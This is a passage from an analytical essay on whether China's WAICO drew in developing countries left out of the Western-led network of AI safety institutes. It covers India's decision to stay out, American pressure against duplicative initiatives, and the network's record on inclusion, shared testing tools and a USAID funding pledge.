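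The remaining 33 members on the list had signed neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul statement. This fits Adan's claim a little better, since the essay was about Western-led talks in general. But the later summits in Paris and New Delhi included many more countries, so some of the 33 had probably joined them before WAICO began. Pakistan and South Africa are the most suggestive cases, because their representatives complained in Geneva about who writes the rules and both countries became founding members of WAICO the same month. But Pakistan has been close to China for decades and might well have signed without any grievance about AI.

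Countries also have more ordinary reasons to join WAICO, which promises training and technology. The Network offers little of either. State media reported that China has committed 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), but nobody has independently confirmed the figure. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not mention the Network in its account of the signing.

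Adan was right that a rival organisation would appear and that many developing countries would join it. The evidence that their exclusion from the Network caused this is weak. The exclusion came before the rival organisation, but at most it probably made China's offer a little more attractive. Joining also doesn't show much loyalty to China. Segun and colleagues accused both American and Chinese interests of something like a "digital land grab" in Africa.

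### India stays out of WAICO

India is the clearest counterexample. It had signed both summit statements, its officials had shown interest in the Network, and it had been outside the Network for almost two years when WAICO began. It still decided not to join WAICO, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*. An opinion article in The Week suggested that security concerns and India's relations with other powers might be the reason. It warned that India could end up isolated, because many of its BRICS partners had joined WAICO and India was preparing to host the BRICS summit.

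India supported the group in New Delhi and later signed the American declaration on AI supply chains, so a country left out of one group evidently does not have to join the opposing one.

The United States may be making it harder to combine the two sides. ChinaTechNews.com also described a draft State Department letter warning the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June against "duplicative initiatives". The draft named neither China nor WAICO, and the department had not sent it by mid-August. If the United States asks governments to choose, countries like Kenya will find it harder to belong to both groups, and Adan's prediction will look more plausible.

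### What the members did about inclusion

The members had promised in their Mission Statement to engage countries at all levels of development. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, scientists from governments outside the Network joined the San Francisco meeting in November 2024, but the department did not name the countries, so it is unclear how many were poor. The British accounts of later meetings mention researchers, companies and civil society organisations but do not identify any guests from the governments of developing countries. The members planned to meet in New Delhi in February 2026, when officials from many of these governments would also be in the city.

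The members have done best on publishing tools. Their guidance, test questions and software are free for anyone to use, and the joint tests have covered several languages spoken mainly in developing countries. Thigo's complaint about computing power still applies, because free software is of limited use to a team that cannot afford to run the models. The advice to repeat tests and report the uncertainty in the results is sound, but it is harder for such a team to follow because it makes testing more expensive.

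The record is weakest on funding. The United States promised $3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID, for safe and responsible AI in the agency's partner countries, but the announcement did not name any recipients or projects.

The money was for the American fiscal year that ended in September 2025. President Trump ordered a pause in foreign aid on 20 January 2025, two months after the San Francisco meeting, and USAID stopped running aid programmes that July. USAID may have paid out some of the money before the pause, or another department may have taken over a project. Nobody seems to have published an account of what the agency spent, and no other member has publicly offered to replace the money.
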